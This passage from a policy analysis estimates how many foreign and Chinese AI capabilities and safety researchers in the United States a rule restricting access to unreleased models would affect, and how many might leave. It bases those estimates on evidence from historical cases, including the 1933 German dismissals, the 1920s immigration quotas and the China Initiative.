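Indians and Chinese, the two largest foreign groups, wait longest for green cards, so they probably make up a larger share of foreign persons than of the foreign-born. If 15 to 40 percent of capabilities researchers were educated in China, and the same 40 to 60 percent of them are foreign persons, then Chinese foreign persons make up roughly 5 to 25 percent of capabilities researchers. Including the other countries that American rules usually target, such as Russia and Iran, would raise this share a little.

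The number of researchers affected depends on how widely the government draws the rule. Just Security separates most employees, who need only basic screening, from those who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests, and from the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It gives no numbers for these groups. A rule on raw weights might cover one researcher in ten. A rule on all use of unreleased models would cover nearly every capabilities researcher at a frontier developer, perhaps 80 to 100 percent, because they work on those models.

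### Counting safety researchers

The safety field is much smaller. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a 2025 census that found about 600 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide at 68 active organisations, and about 500 people in governance and policy. The technical group had been growing by 21 percent a year and at that rate would reach nearly 800 by the end of 2026.

The census lists organisations rather than people. Its larger entries include Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 technical staff, Anthropic with 40, METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models) with 31, Google DeepMind with 30 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29. OpenAI has only 15. Roughly 360 of the 620 active positions are at organisations with their main office in the United States and 140 at those based in Britain, counting Google DeepMind as British. Only 10 are listed under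 a Chinese group, at Peking University, and one reader objected that the census had missed several others in China.

The census headcounts are estimates from public websites, and some are clearly wrong. The census lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, but the census figure is 10. The entries for frontier developers also look low.

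A more serious problem is that the census covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, while many safety researchers work elsewhere, especially in ordinary university departments. Of the safety papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two other leading machine-learning conferences, only about one in six had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. EA Crux Project also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, though this estimate covers more than technical research.

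Adding a year of growth to the census figure gives about 450 technical safety researchers in the United States. A reasonable upper figure is 1,500, which allows for universities and for larger teams at the developers. The June order also affected testers in Britain, whom a count of US-based researchers leaves out.

Nobody appears to have published the nationalities of these researchers. The best substitute is the make-up of MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that trains safety researchers. It had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and it says about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. That is roughly 360 people, more than half the number in the 2025 census, so the make-up of MATS is good evidence of the make-up of the field.

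MATS accepts all nationalities and describes roughly half of its fellows as international. It does not define "international", which might include British fellows who work in London and never need an American visa. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says it provides J-1 exchange visas for non-Americans but offers no visa support in London. A fellow who comes to Berkeley on a J-1 is a foreign person, so American rules can apply to some safety researchers from the first weeks of their careers.

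MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares results by gender and race for about 2,200 people who applied for some 120 places in summer 2026. It does not report nationality or visa status, and race is no substitute, since an Asian fellow may well be American. Any estimate of the share of Chinese citizens in American safety research is therefore close to a guess, and a range of 2 to 15 percent mostly reflects the lack of data.

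Safety researchers also differ more in the access they need. Many study public models or models whose weights anyone can download. In the census figures, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and METR employ only about a quarter of the safety researchers at American organisations. If the developers' teams are several times larger than the census shows, or if university researchers test unreleased models under contract, the share who need access to unreleased models could reach 80 percent.

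### Ranges for both groups

The table combines these figures for researchers based in the United States. Its last two rows assume a rule that forbids any use of unreleased models. The low end of each range uses every low assumption and the high end uses every high one, so the true numbers probably lie well inside the ranges. Reasonable middle values for foreign persons who need unreleased models are about 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers.

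| Group in the United States | Capabilities researchers at frontier developers | Technical safety researchers at all employers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 2,000–6,000 | 450–1,500 | Partial counts |
| Born or educated abroad | 1,200–4,200 (60–70%) | 180–900 (40–60%) | Samples of authors; one training programme |
| Foreign persons | 500–2,400 (25–40%) | 90–600 (20–40%) | Mostly assumption |
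| Chinese foreign persons | 100–1,500 (5–25%) | 10–225 (2–15%) | Mostly assumption; close to a guess for safety |
| Foreign persons who need unreleased models | 400–2,400 | 20–480 | Assumption |
| Chinese foreign persons who need unreleased models | 80–1,500 | 2–180 | Assumption |

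## Scientists driven out or shut out before 2000

After counting the researchers a rule would affect, an analyst has to estimate how many of them would leave. Governments expelled, excluded or frightened scientists because of their origins several times in the twentieth century, and economists have traced what happened to many of them. The share who left ranged from almost nobody to most of the group, depending mainly on how the government treated those already in the country.

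### Germany from 1933

On April 7, 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a civil service law that it used to remove academics with at least one Jewish grandparent from the universities. Some, including those who had fought in the First World War, kept their posts until 1935. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Persecution and Escape*, identified 1,370 academics who lost their positions and traced the movements of 1,327 of them. Of these, 52 percent had left Germany by January 1935, 74 percent by January 1939 and 81 percent by January 1945. The Nazis murdered about 6 percent, directly or indirectly.

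Among academics whom the state had barred from their profession, about 30 percent of those still in Germany left in each of the first two years, and about 14 percent in each of the next four. They emigrated far more often than other German Jews, 31 percent of whom had left by 1939. Even so, a quarter of them had not left after almost six years. Some had died in Germany, and others could not find a post or a visa.

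By 1945, 473 of the academics were in the United States and 246 in Britain, together roughly two-thirds of all who emigrated. Another 67 were in what became Israel, 46 in Switzerland and 36 in Turkey. Former colleagues who had emigrated early strongly influenced who escaped and where they went. Becker and colleagues compared academics with different numbers of these contacts, allowing for differences in age, reputation, languages and past departments. An academic with ten more contacts was 5 percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939. Contacts in Britain or the United States made a move there more likely and a move elsewhere less likely.

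The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen for Cambridge and then New York University. He found his former colleague Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, later helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky, and eventually brought him to New York.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the dismissals and wartime bombing affected German departments. A 10 percent loss of human capital lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies), and the effect persisted in the long run. A 10 percent loss of buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary.

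However, Waldinger's earlier *Peer effects in science* followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found that losing local colleagues, even excellent ones, did not affect the productivity of those who stayed. The lasting damage came about because the departments then hired weaker scientists and their doctoral students did worse.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines what the United States gained in chemistry, where patents are a good record of new ideas. Universities in Germany and Austria dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists between 1933 and 1941. Of those dismissed, 26 went on to work in the United States and another 26 in Britain.

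The economists studied the 166 US Patent Office technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held patents. At least one émigré to America held a patent in 60 of these classes. The other 106, where the only such chemists with patents had not come to America, served as the comparison group. The economists measured how patenting by American inventors changed after the dismissals, excluding the émigrés' own patents. On their most cautious estimate, the émigré classes gained 75 more patents per class per year than the comparison classes, a 31 percent increase. The journal version, *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014), also reports 31 percent.

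Émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow, so the economists predicted where they would work from the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. Nobody had chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. The estimate rose to 71 percent. The economists attribute the rise to America receiving people and fields with weaker prospects. British universities hired many of the most prominent refugees first, and some American employers, including the chemical company DuPont, rejected Jewish chemists.

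Either percentage should be used with caution. When the economists accounted for each patent class's earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant. The implied total is also surprisingly large, at about 4,500 extra patents a year (75 in each of 60 classes), though one patent can count in several classes. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held any US patents, 157 between them, so almost all of the effect would have to come from other people. The inventor records suggest that it did, since most of the growth came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields, while established American inventors did not become more productive.

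Immigrant scientists do not always have this effect. Moser and colleagues cite a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that American mathematicians published less in the fields that Soviet émigrés joined. The two groups may have competed for a fixed supply of journal space and other resources.

### The American quotas of the 1920s

The US quota acts of 1921 and 1924 restricted entry but did not affect scientists already in the country. The 1924 act limited yearly immigration from each country to 2 percent of the number of people from that country counted in the 1890 census. This favoured Britain and Germany over Italy, Poland and Russia, whose emigrants had mostly arrived after 1890. Congress wanted to keep out low-skilled workers, so it exempted students and established professors.

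Many of the exempted people stopped coming anyway. In *Immigration and Innovation*, Moser, Parsa and San (2025) used a 1956 directory with biographies of 82,094 scientists to work out when those born in Europe had reached the United States. Arrivals from eastern and southern Europe kept pace with arrivals from northern and western Europe until 1924, then fell behind. If the old ratio had continued, the United States would have had 1,164 more scientists from eastern and southern Europe by 1956 than the 2,066 it actually had, a shortfall of about 36 percent.

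An estimated 670 of the missing scientists would have come as students and 122 as professors, although the law exempted both groups from the quota. Moser and colleagues suggest that declaring certain nationalities unwanted discouraged people from coming. The exemptions were also narrow. A professor needed two years in the job, and a student could enter only to study, so a young Pole who hoped to work in America after her doctorate still had to worry about the quota.

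The 1,164 figure is probably too high. The comparison group includes Germany, and refugees from the Nazis increased arrivals from there in the 1930s. The Soviet Union almost completely stopped emigration, and the war and the Holocaust killed many people who might have come from Poland or Hungary. These events would have reduced arrivals from eastern Europe even without quotas. But the decline began soon after 1924, before most of them, so the quotas very likely explain a good part of it.

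Few European-born scientists already in the United States left. Moser and colleagues also traced those listed in the directory's 1921 edition. Of the 121 from eastern and southern Europe, 95.0 percent stayed in the United States for the rest of their lives, compared with 93.6 percent of the 380 from northern and western Europe. Only about six people in the first group left, so the comparison could have missed a small effect of the quotas, but not a large one. The quotas therefore caused pipeline loss but no measurable rise in departures.

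Few of the missing scientists have been found elsewhere. Some Jewish scientists went to Palestine. In 1925, 15 arrived there from eastern and southern Europe, while one went to the United States. From then until 1950, arrivals in Palestine averaged 2.3 a year, or fewer than 60 people in all. Most of the others presumably stayed in Europe or never became scientists, and many of the Jews among them would not have survived the war.

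Moser and colleagues measured the effect on invention by sorting American physical scientists into 646 research fields. They compared the 332 fields in which scientists based in eastern and southern Europe had been publishing before the quotas with the other 314. After 1924, American scientists produced 29 percent fewer patents in the 332 fields than would be expected from the other 314. The gap was 51 percent in fields where most of the scientists had been in eastern and southern Europe, though that estimate is less certain. Canada had no such quotas, and its scientists showed no significant decline in the same fields, which makes it less likely that the fields were declining anyway.

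The estimated decline in invention has changed a great deal between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *The Scientific Cost of Immigrant Quotas* (2021) quotes a figure of 68 percent from an earlier version, which has since been superseded. The conclusion of the 2025 paper still gives "roughly two thirds", apparently left over from that version. The estimated number of missing scientists has barely changed; Moser and San (2019) put it at 1,170 in *Immigration, Science and Invention*. The evidence on migration is therefore stronger than the evidence on invention.

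In the 2025 paper, the loss of the missing scientists' own patents explains only about 6 percent of the decline in invention. Most of the decline came from US-born scientists, who moved out of the exposed fields or patented less within them. Researchers who had worked in these fields before 1924 patented about 10 percent less afterwards than those in other fields. This is hard to reconcile with Waldinger's finding that German scientists did not suffer from losing their local colleagues. Scientists may influence others in their field more than they influence local colleagues, or part of the American decline may have had another cause.

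One possible explanation for the fall in patenting is the loss of ordinary workers. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that where the quotas cut immigration more, patenting fell by 11 percent among inventors and by 15 percent at the county level. It fell most at firms that relied on large workplaces. A factory that could no longer find enough labourers may have had less use for new machinery, regardless of who designed it.

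### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources) is the usual example of what a country risks by driving out a foreign scientist. He moved from China to the United States in 1935 to study, joined the California Institute of Technology and became one of the leading American theorists of rocketry. During the Second World War the US Army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. By 1949 he was preparing to apply for US citizenship.

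In 1950 the US government withdrew Qian's security clearance and accused him of being a communist. According to Day's *A dragon in winter*, the evidence consisted of friendships and social gatherings from his student days in the 1930s. Two weeks later Qian announced that he was moving to China for good. He then changed his mind and tried to clear his name, but officials kept him under virtual house arrest for five years without charging him. They reasoned that by then he would know no valuable secrets. In 1955 Washington and Beijing reached a deal on his return, and the United States deported him.

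Qian is popularly known as the founder of China's missile programme, as in the South China Morning Post profile *US outcast who founded missile programme*, and he did have a leading part in it. He became the first head of the country's missile research academy, but China had so few trained people that he had to begin by teaching aeronautical engineering. Wenxuecity's *Qian Xuesen Laid Foundation For Space Rise in China* quotes his biographer Iris Chang, who credits him with starting and overseeing work on some of China's earliest missiles, its first satellite and the systems for tracking them. She adds that he devised a management structure that let different groups of experts work together.

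China's first missile was a Soviet design. The Federation of American Scientists' *DF-1* explains that, under an agreement for 1957 to 1962, the Soviet Union gave China sample missiles, production licences and technical documents for its R-1 and R-2 rockets. The R-2 was a modified German V-2. Chinese engineers set out to copy the R-2, but Soviet experts withdrew with their technical data as the work was nearing its end, according to Our China Story's *5 November 1960*. The copy, called the DF-1, flew on November 5, 1960.

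The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, from April 1962, also describes Chinese progress on missiles and nuclear weapons as heavily dependent on Soviet assistance. The analysts admitted that they knew little about the kind and amount of that help, but judged that by mid-1960 both programmes were probably advanced enough to survive without it. Qian's students and his way of organising research would have been most valuable from then on, when China had to design its own missiles.

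American officials have more specifically accused Qian of taking Titan intercontinental missile technology to China, in a 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing and then in the Cox Report, a congressional report on Chinese espionage. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this cannot be true, because the government awarded the first Titan development contract in October 1955, after Qian had left. The Cox Report also presumed that he had been a spy, but neither Day nor Chang found convincing evidence of this.

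No one knows how much Qian sped up China's missile program. Chang called Qian's years of missile work murky, and other accounts are slanted in opposite directions. Chinese state media promoted him as the father of the country's rocketry, mostly after 1989, while some American writers wanted to see him as a master spy. Qian himself rejected the title of father, saying that such projects took the combined work of millions of people. China would almost certainly have built missiles without him, because it had Soviet designs and a government determined to use them. He may have saved it several years, but there is no comparison case to measure that against.

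The case shows a flaw in the five-year confinement. Holding a scientist for years can make his secrets worthless, but it does much less to reduce his ability to train students, judge designs and run a large project.

### Los Alamos after Wen Ho Lee

In March 1999 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist and US citizen. Investigators suspected him of giving warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but they indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, and the government held him for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the way the government had treated him.

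Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, and press reports described falling interest among Asian applicants and low morale among Asian staff. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody appears to have published a study of applications or resignations that uses a comparison group, as the studies of 1933 and the quotas do.

Such a study would be difficult even with the laboratory's records. The Energy Department introduced lie-detector tests and tighter limits on foreign visitors at about the same time, and technology companies were offering computer scientists far higher pay at the height of the dot-com boom. A useful study would compare the weapons laboratories with the department's open-science laboratories, which recruited similar people but held few secrets. It would also have to follow applicants to their next jobs, because a physicist who avoided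 Los Alamos for a company in California was lost to the government but not to the United States. Much better data exist for the China Initiative, which came two decades later.

### What carries over to AI

German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists, which is close to a reasonable middle estimate of about 100 foreign safety researchers in the United States who need unreleased models. If the patent studies are roughly right, a few dozen departures from a group that small can change a field in both the country the migrants leave and the one they join, mainly through the newcomers they attract and train. Safety researchers should also be drawn to places where former colleagues have settled, as the earlier scientists were. If the first few to leave an American developer all settle in London, later ones will probably find it easier to follow them there than to go anywhere else.

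An AI rule would probably cause a far lower departure rate than the German one of about 30 percent a year. Jewish academics had lost their livelihoods and were increasingly in danger of their lives, whereas a researcher who loses access to a model in San Francisco can usually find other well-paid work. Scientists already in America barely responded to the quotas of the 1920s, but researchers may respond more to an access rule, because it would interfere with their work and the quotas did not. The quotas are a better guide to how a rule would affect new arrivals. They suggest that exempting students and professors does not fully protect recruitment from the restricted countries.

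Distance also mattered more then. Between 1954, when American officials refused the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős a re-entry visa, and 1963, when he could return, the American share of his new co-authors was 24 percent, down from 60 percent. An AI researcher in Toronto can now discuss a published result with colleagues in California the same afternoon, so a move abroad should do less damage to open research. It can still cut researchers off from private code and from tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together rather than through papers.

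The greatest difference is equipment. A refugee mathematician in 1934 needed a desk and a library, and a chemist needed a laboratory that many universities could provide. Few employers in any country have enough chips to train a frontier model. Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings may not hold for capabilities research, because it comes from a period when equipment was much cheaper. The need for chips gives researchers a reason to stay with a large American developer and limits what another country gains if they leave. Where computing power is scarce, newcomers might compete with local researchers for it, as the Soviet mathematicians may have competed with Americans for journal space.

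## The China Initiative and the scientists who left

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. He listed universities and research institutions among the places under threat (Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). The Justice Department programme put no new limits on Chinese researchers' work. Prosecutors used existing laws on theft, fraud and false statements, and other scientists of Chinese descent did not know who would be prosecuted next. The programme is therefore a useful test of how many researchers leave out of fear when no rule forbids their work.

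Few of the academic cases involved spying. Prosecutors typically accused professors of not mentioning a post or funding in China when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were under open investigation and about two dozen faced criminal charges. The whole programme, which also pursued company employees and hackers, brought 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review count cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024).

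The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, began its own inquiries into foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90 percent of the cases concerned China. Some of these scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

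The Justice Department ended the Initiative on February 23, 2022, and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that the department cited "perceptions" that the programme unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal, though the department did not concede that those perceptions were right.

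### What the programme caught

The programme's defenders can point to real thefts. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal trade secrets from American aviation companies. They can also argue that undisclosed foreign posts matter even without theft, because a funding agency needs to know whether a scientist has already promised the same time or results to another government. In December 2021 a Boston jury found that the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, had lied about his ties to a university in Wuhan and to a Chinese recruitment scheme.

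The funding agencies found more breaches than the prosecutors did. AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* reports that the National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 others between 2019 and October 2023 after investigating foreign affiliations. These were agency decisions, which require less proof than a criminal conviction.

The academic cases mostly went badly for the government in court. Chemistry World reports that many ended in dismissal, while Physics World says most ended in acquittals or hung juries. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the investigations turned up very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. The record supports the initiative's defenders on corporate theft and partly on disclosure, but it gives little support to the idea that many professors were passing secrets to Beijing.

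A defender could reply that prosecutions also deter thefts, and that deterred thefts don't appear in a list of convictions. Nobody seems to have measured this deterrent effect. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* describes policies of this kind as "having an effect", because joint American and Chinese research on critical technologies peaked in 2019 and then fell. But joint papers are mostly public, so their decline is weak evidence of how many secrets the programme protected.

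### Following scientists through their papers

Governments rarely record that a scientist has emigrated, let alone why, but scientific papers list each author's institution. Xie, Lin and colleagues used these affiliations to estimate migration in the final version of *Caught in the crossfire*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2023.

The researchers started with Microsoft Academic Graph, a database covering more than 200 million scientists, and selected authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames. They removed anyone with a gap of more than five years between papers, since the database had probably merged two people with the same name. They then looked for authors whose first paper listed an American affiliation and who later published only from other countries. They dated each departure to the author's first paper after the last American one.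 For example, a chemist who published from Stanford between 2012 and 2018, and then from Fudan University in Shanghai in 2019, counts as having left in 2019.

Surnames are an imperfect guide to Chinese descent. The method misses women who took a non-Chinese husband's name, and it can include Koreans called Lee. It also groups third-generation Californians with recent arrivals from Wuhan, which suits a study of the Initiative because both might have felt under suspicion.

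According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, the published study found 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. These figures imply that yearly moves there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760, while moves to all other countries rose from about 470 to 860.

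More than 1,000 life scientists left in 2021, the largest group, and Chemistry World reports about 900 departures in mathematics and the physical sciences. Engineering and computer science, the group that includes AI, was smaller. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, who announced in 2019 that he would leave UCLA for China, became a symbol of the losses. An article popular on Chinese social media sarcastically thanked Donald Trump for sending him back.

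Press reports often use figures from different versions of the study. Lo's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions* uses the 2022 preprint, whose figure of 1,490 for 2021 covers only moves to China. The published figure of 2,621 covers all destinations.

The study also included a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent, which the Asian American Scholar Forum ran between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 65 percent worried about working with colleagues in China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of this group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Sixty-one percent of all respondents had thought about leaving the United States, with junior faculty and grant holders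 the most likely to have considered it.

Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm. The Forum, founded in response to Chen's arrest, sent the invitations through its own members and Chinese-American professional associations. People with a grievance had more reason to answer, and they knew what the survey was for. But the survey could not reach scientists who had already left.

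Many more researchers think about leaving than leave. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, a loss of a little over 2 percent a year. In the PNAS survey, 89 percent of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

### Why the 75 percent is not the programme's effect

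The supplement to the PNAS study, as quoted in Chemistry World, describes a departure rate "75% higher" in the last three years, but the quoted phrase does not make the baseline clear. Most accounts of the study say that departures rose by 75 percent after the Initiative began.

Average annual departures can be much higher after 2018 than before it even if the growth rate never changed. If departures had grown by a steady 10.2 percent a year, they would have risen from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the last three years would have averaged 74 percent more than the first nine. The total would have been about 19,500, close to the 19,955 in the study. If departures had instead grown steadily but more slowly until 2018, then jumped by 75 percent between 2018 and 2021, the total would have been about 17,200. The published totals therefore fit steady growth better than a sharp break, though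 an uneven rise before 2018 could also explain them.

Xie and colleagues' preprint allows a more direct check because it gives the number of moves to China by year and field. The last two columns of the table project the pre-2018 trend forward in two ways. One adds the average yearly increase from 2010 to 2018, and the other keeps the same percentage growth.

| Field | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 with the same yearly increase | 2021 with the same percentage growth |
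|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 241 | 278 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 516 | 611 |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 491 | 593 |
| All fields, including social science | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 1,322 | 1,577 |

Moves to China in 2021 were 13 percent above the first projection and 6 percent below the second. In engineering and computer science, they were 24 percent above the first and 7 percent above the second. Moves by life scientists, whom the NIH investigated most heavily, were below both projections. An effect is still possible, but these figures provide little evidence of one near 75 percent.

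An older count also shows that the rise began before the Initiative. Optics & Photonics News' *More Expat Chinese Scientists Are Returning to China* describes a study of scientists who first published in China and then worked abroad. It found that returns from the United States rose 69 percent, from 2,703 in 2010 to 4,569 in 2017. Xie and colleagues count only people who first published in the United States, so their totals leave out this larger group.

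The number of scientists who could leave was growing too. In 2020 American universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to students from China. If 87 percent of them stayed, the average for earlier years, that year's graduates added about 5,000 people who could later leave. Departures can therefore rise even when the departure rate does not. For example, if 1,000 of 50,000 scientists leave in one year and 1,750 of 87,500 leave a few years later, departures rise by 75 percent but the rate stays at 2 percent.

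To calculate the real departure rate, an analyst would need to count everyone with a Chinese surname who had begun publishing in the United States and still worked there at the start of each year. The count should exclude people who had stopped publishing, because publication records would not show their later moves. It should also separate recent graduates from established professors, because young researchers move more often, so a younger population would have a higher departure rate even if nobody became more afraid. The same calculation for another group, such as scientists of Indian descent, would show how much of any change was specific to the Chinese group.

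Some recorded departures may be changes in listed affiliation rather than moves. Before 2018 a professor might have held posts in both countries and listed both on papers. Once the investigations made this risky, someone who already lived mainly in Beijing could drop the American affiliation and appear to have emigrated.

Another problem is that the database ends in December 2021, which inflates the number of departures in the most recent years. A scientist who spent 2021 in Shanghai and returned to Boston in 2022 is counted as having left, while someone who made the same trip in 2013 is not, because later American papers show the return. Publication delays have the opposite effect, since a scientist who moved in 2021 may not have published from the new address until 2022.

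The pandemic also disrupted moves. The preprint's count of moves to China rose by only 4 percent in 2020, when travel was very difficult, and then by 23 percent in 2021. The 2021 count probably includes some people who had postponed leaving. Hostility towards Asian people in the United States also increased. When respondents to the survey were asked why they felt unsafe as researchers, 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, almost as many as the 67 percent who cited government investigations.

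Chinese universities were meanwhile making better offers. The government had run a recruitment scheme for younger scientists, the Junior Thousand Talents Program, since 2013, and research budgets were growing fast. Between 2003 and 2022, the best-performing Chinese scientists in the United States became about 3 percentage points more likely to return than their weaker colleagues, according to Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Better offers would explain that pattern well. Fear would too, because the best scientists have the most choice about where to work. Prominent scientists have kept leaving since the Initiative closed. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen who had moved to top jobs in China so far that year.

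### Comparing exposed researchers with others

Economists have used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of American policy from these other changes. They compare researchers threatened by the tension with similar researchers who were not. If both groups followed the same trend beforehand and then diverged, the gap is an estimate of the effect.

Flynn and colleagues come closest to measuring a departure rate. They used CVs posted on the website ORCID to follow 50,890 people who finished a science or engineering degree in the United States between 2008 and 2019. They inferred from names which graduates were ethnically Chinese, and checked whether each graduate's first job was in the United States. Before 2016, the share who stayed followed similar trends among Chinese and other graduates. Afterwards, Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points less likely to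 stay, relative to the others. Across the whole sample, 85.3 percent of graduates stayed.

The share who stayed fell by only about 4 percent, but the share who left rose by a much larger percentage. If 14.7 percent would have left anyway, then 18.3 percent left after 2016, about 1.25 times as many (95 percent range roughly 1.1 to 1.4). Less than a quarter of the additional leavers went to other English-speaking countries. Indian graduates' stay rates were stable or rising, so a general loss of interest in American jobs is an unlikely explanation.

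The same economists studied 129,223 people who began doctorates around the world. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, a decline of 15 percent relative to the average. Among those from top-ranked universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Enrolment in China did not rise, and most of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost at least 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019, though they advise caution because people who post CVs on ORCID tend to publish more than others.

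These effects began about two years before the China Initiative, during a presidential campaign in which Donald Trump often attacked China. They also appeared among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, and were larger in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility had more effect than any formal policy. If so, the Initiative caused only part of the rise in departures. However, their data end in 2019, before Chen's arrest and the worst of the fear recorded in the survey, so the later effect may have been greater.

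Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became more likely to leave the United States relative to the second. Jia and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and note that few scientists in either group moved. Only 28.5 percent of the first group had Asian surnames, so the comparison mainly captures the risk of having Chinese collaborators and may understate how Chinese-born scientists reacted.

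Scientists who stayed also produced less work, or less influential work. In the same comparison, the exposed group published about 2 percent fewer medical papers than expected, and citations to their work fell by about 10 percent. Citations may have fallen because the papers were weaker or because others had become reluctant to cite them. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, two of whom said they had lost NIH funding for several years. One of those two had nearly closed a laboratory. Several others said they had given up good projects with Chinese colleagues because any reporting mistake might lead to an investigation.

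Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published about 8 percent fewer papers than matched peers after 2016. They were also 10 percent more likely to stop publishing in any given year, which implies that about 1,860 additional people stopped. Some of them may have joined American companies, so the figure is not an estimate of emigration.

The fall in output among researchers who stayed may well have been a larger loss than the departures. If a frightened group's annual departure rate rises from 2 to 2.5 percent, five more researchers in every 1,000 leave each year. An 8 percent fall in papers is equivalent to losing the work of 80 researchers in every 1,000.

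Research in China suffered too. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, used the publication database Scopus to study researchers in China who had worked with Americans before the Initiative. The average quality of both their papers and their co-authors fell. Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant drop in output among researchers in China who had relied heavily on American papers. They did find that American work's share of Chinese teams' references fell by 1.4 percentage points compared with British work, and by 3.2 points for the most influential recent papers. The two results are compatible if losing an American co-author does more damage than reading fewer American papers, as one would expect if much of the value of collaboration lies in tacit knowledge.

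### How much to raise the departure rate

A multiplier can summarize the evidence. It is the departure rate under a frightening measure divided by the rate without it, and it applies to researchers from the targeted country, including those who have become citizens, in each year the measure lasts. It does not cover displacement, because the Initiative did not bar whole groups from their work.

A reasonable central value is 1.25, from the study of American graduates, which is the only estimate here that uses a comparison group and measures departures directly. The true figure for company researchers could be lower. New graduates have to choose a job anyway, so they can respond to a threat more easily than a professor with a mortgage and children at school, and most staff at frontier developers are past that stage. They also have less to fear from grant rules, since companies pay for their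 research. Flynn and colleagues cite Sim and Hong (2025), who found that the tension made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder.

The low value is 1.1, near the bottom of the statistical range for graduates. The counts of moves to China are consistent with this value, and also with no effect. Tension was already rising in 2016, so the trend up to 2018 may include some of the effect. Moves in 2021 were about 32 percent above the level projected from the average yearly increase between 2010 and 2015. But moves grew by about 14 percent a year both before and after 2015, so a projection based on percentage growth still shows no excess.

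The high multiplier is 1.75, based on the assumption that fear caused the whole increase in the PNAS study. That is too high for the Initiative itself, but it is a useful upper value for AI because a rule that restricted researchers' daily work could frighten them more than a few dozen prosecutions did. If 40 of 1,000 researchers from the targeted country would normally leave in a year, the three multipliers give 44, 50 and 70 departures.

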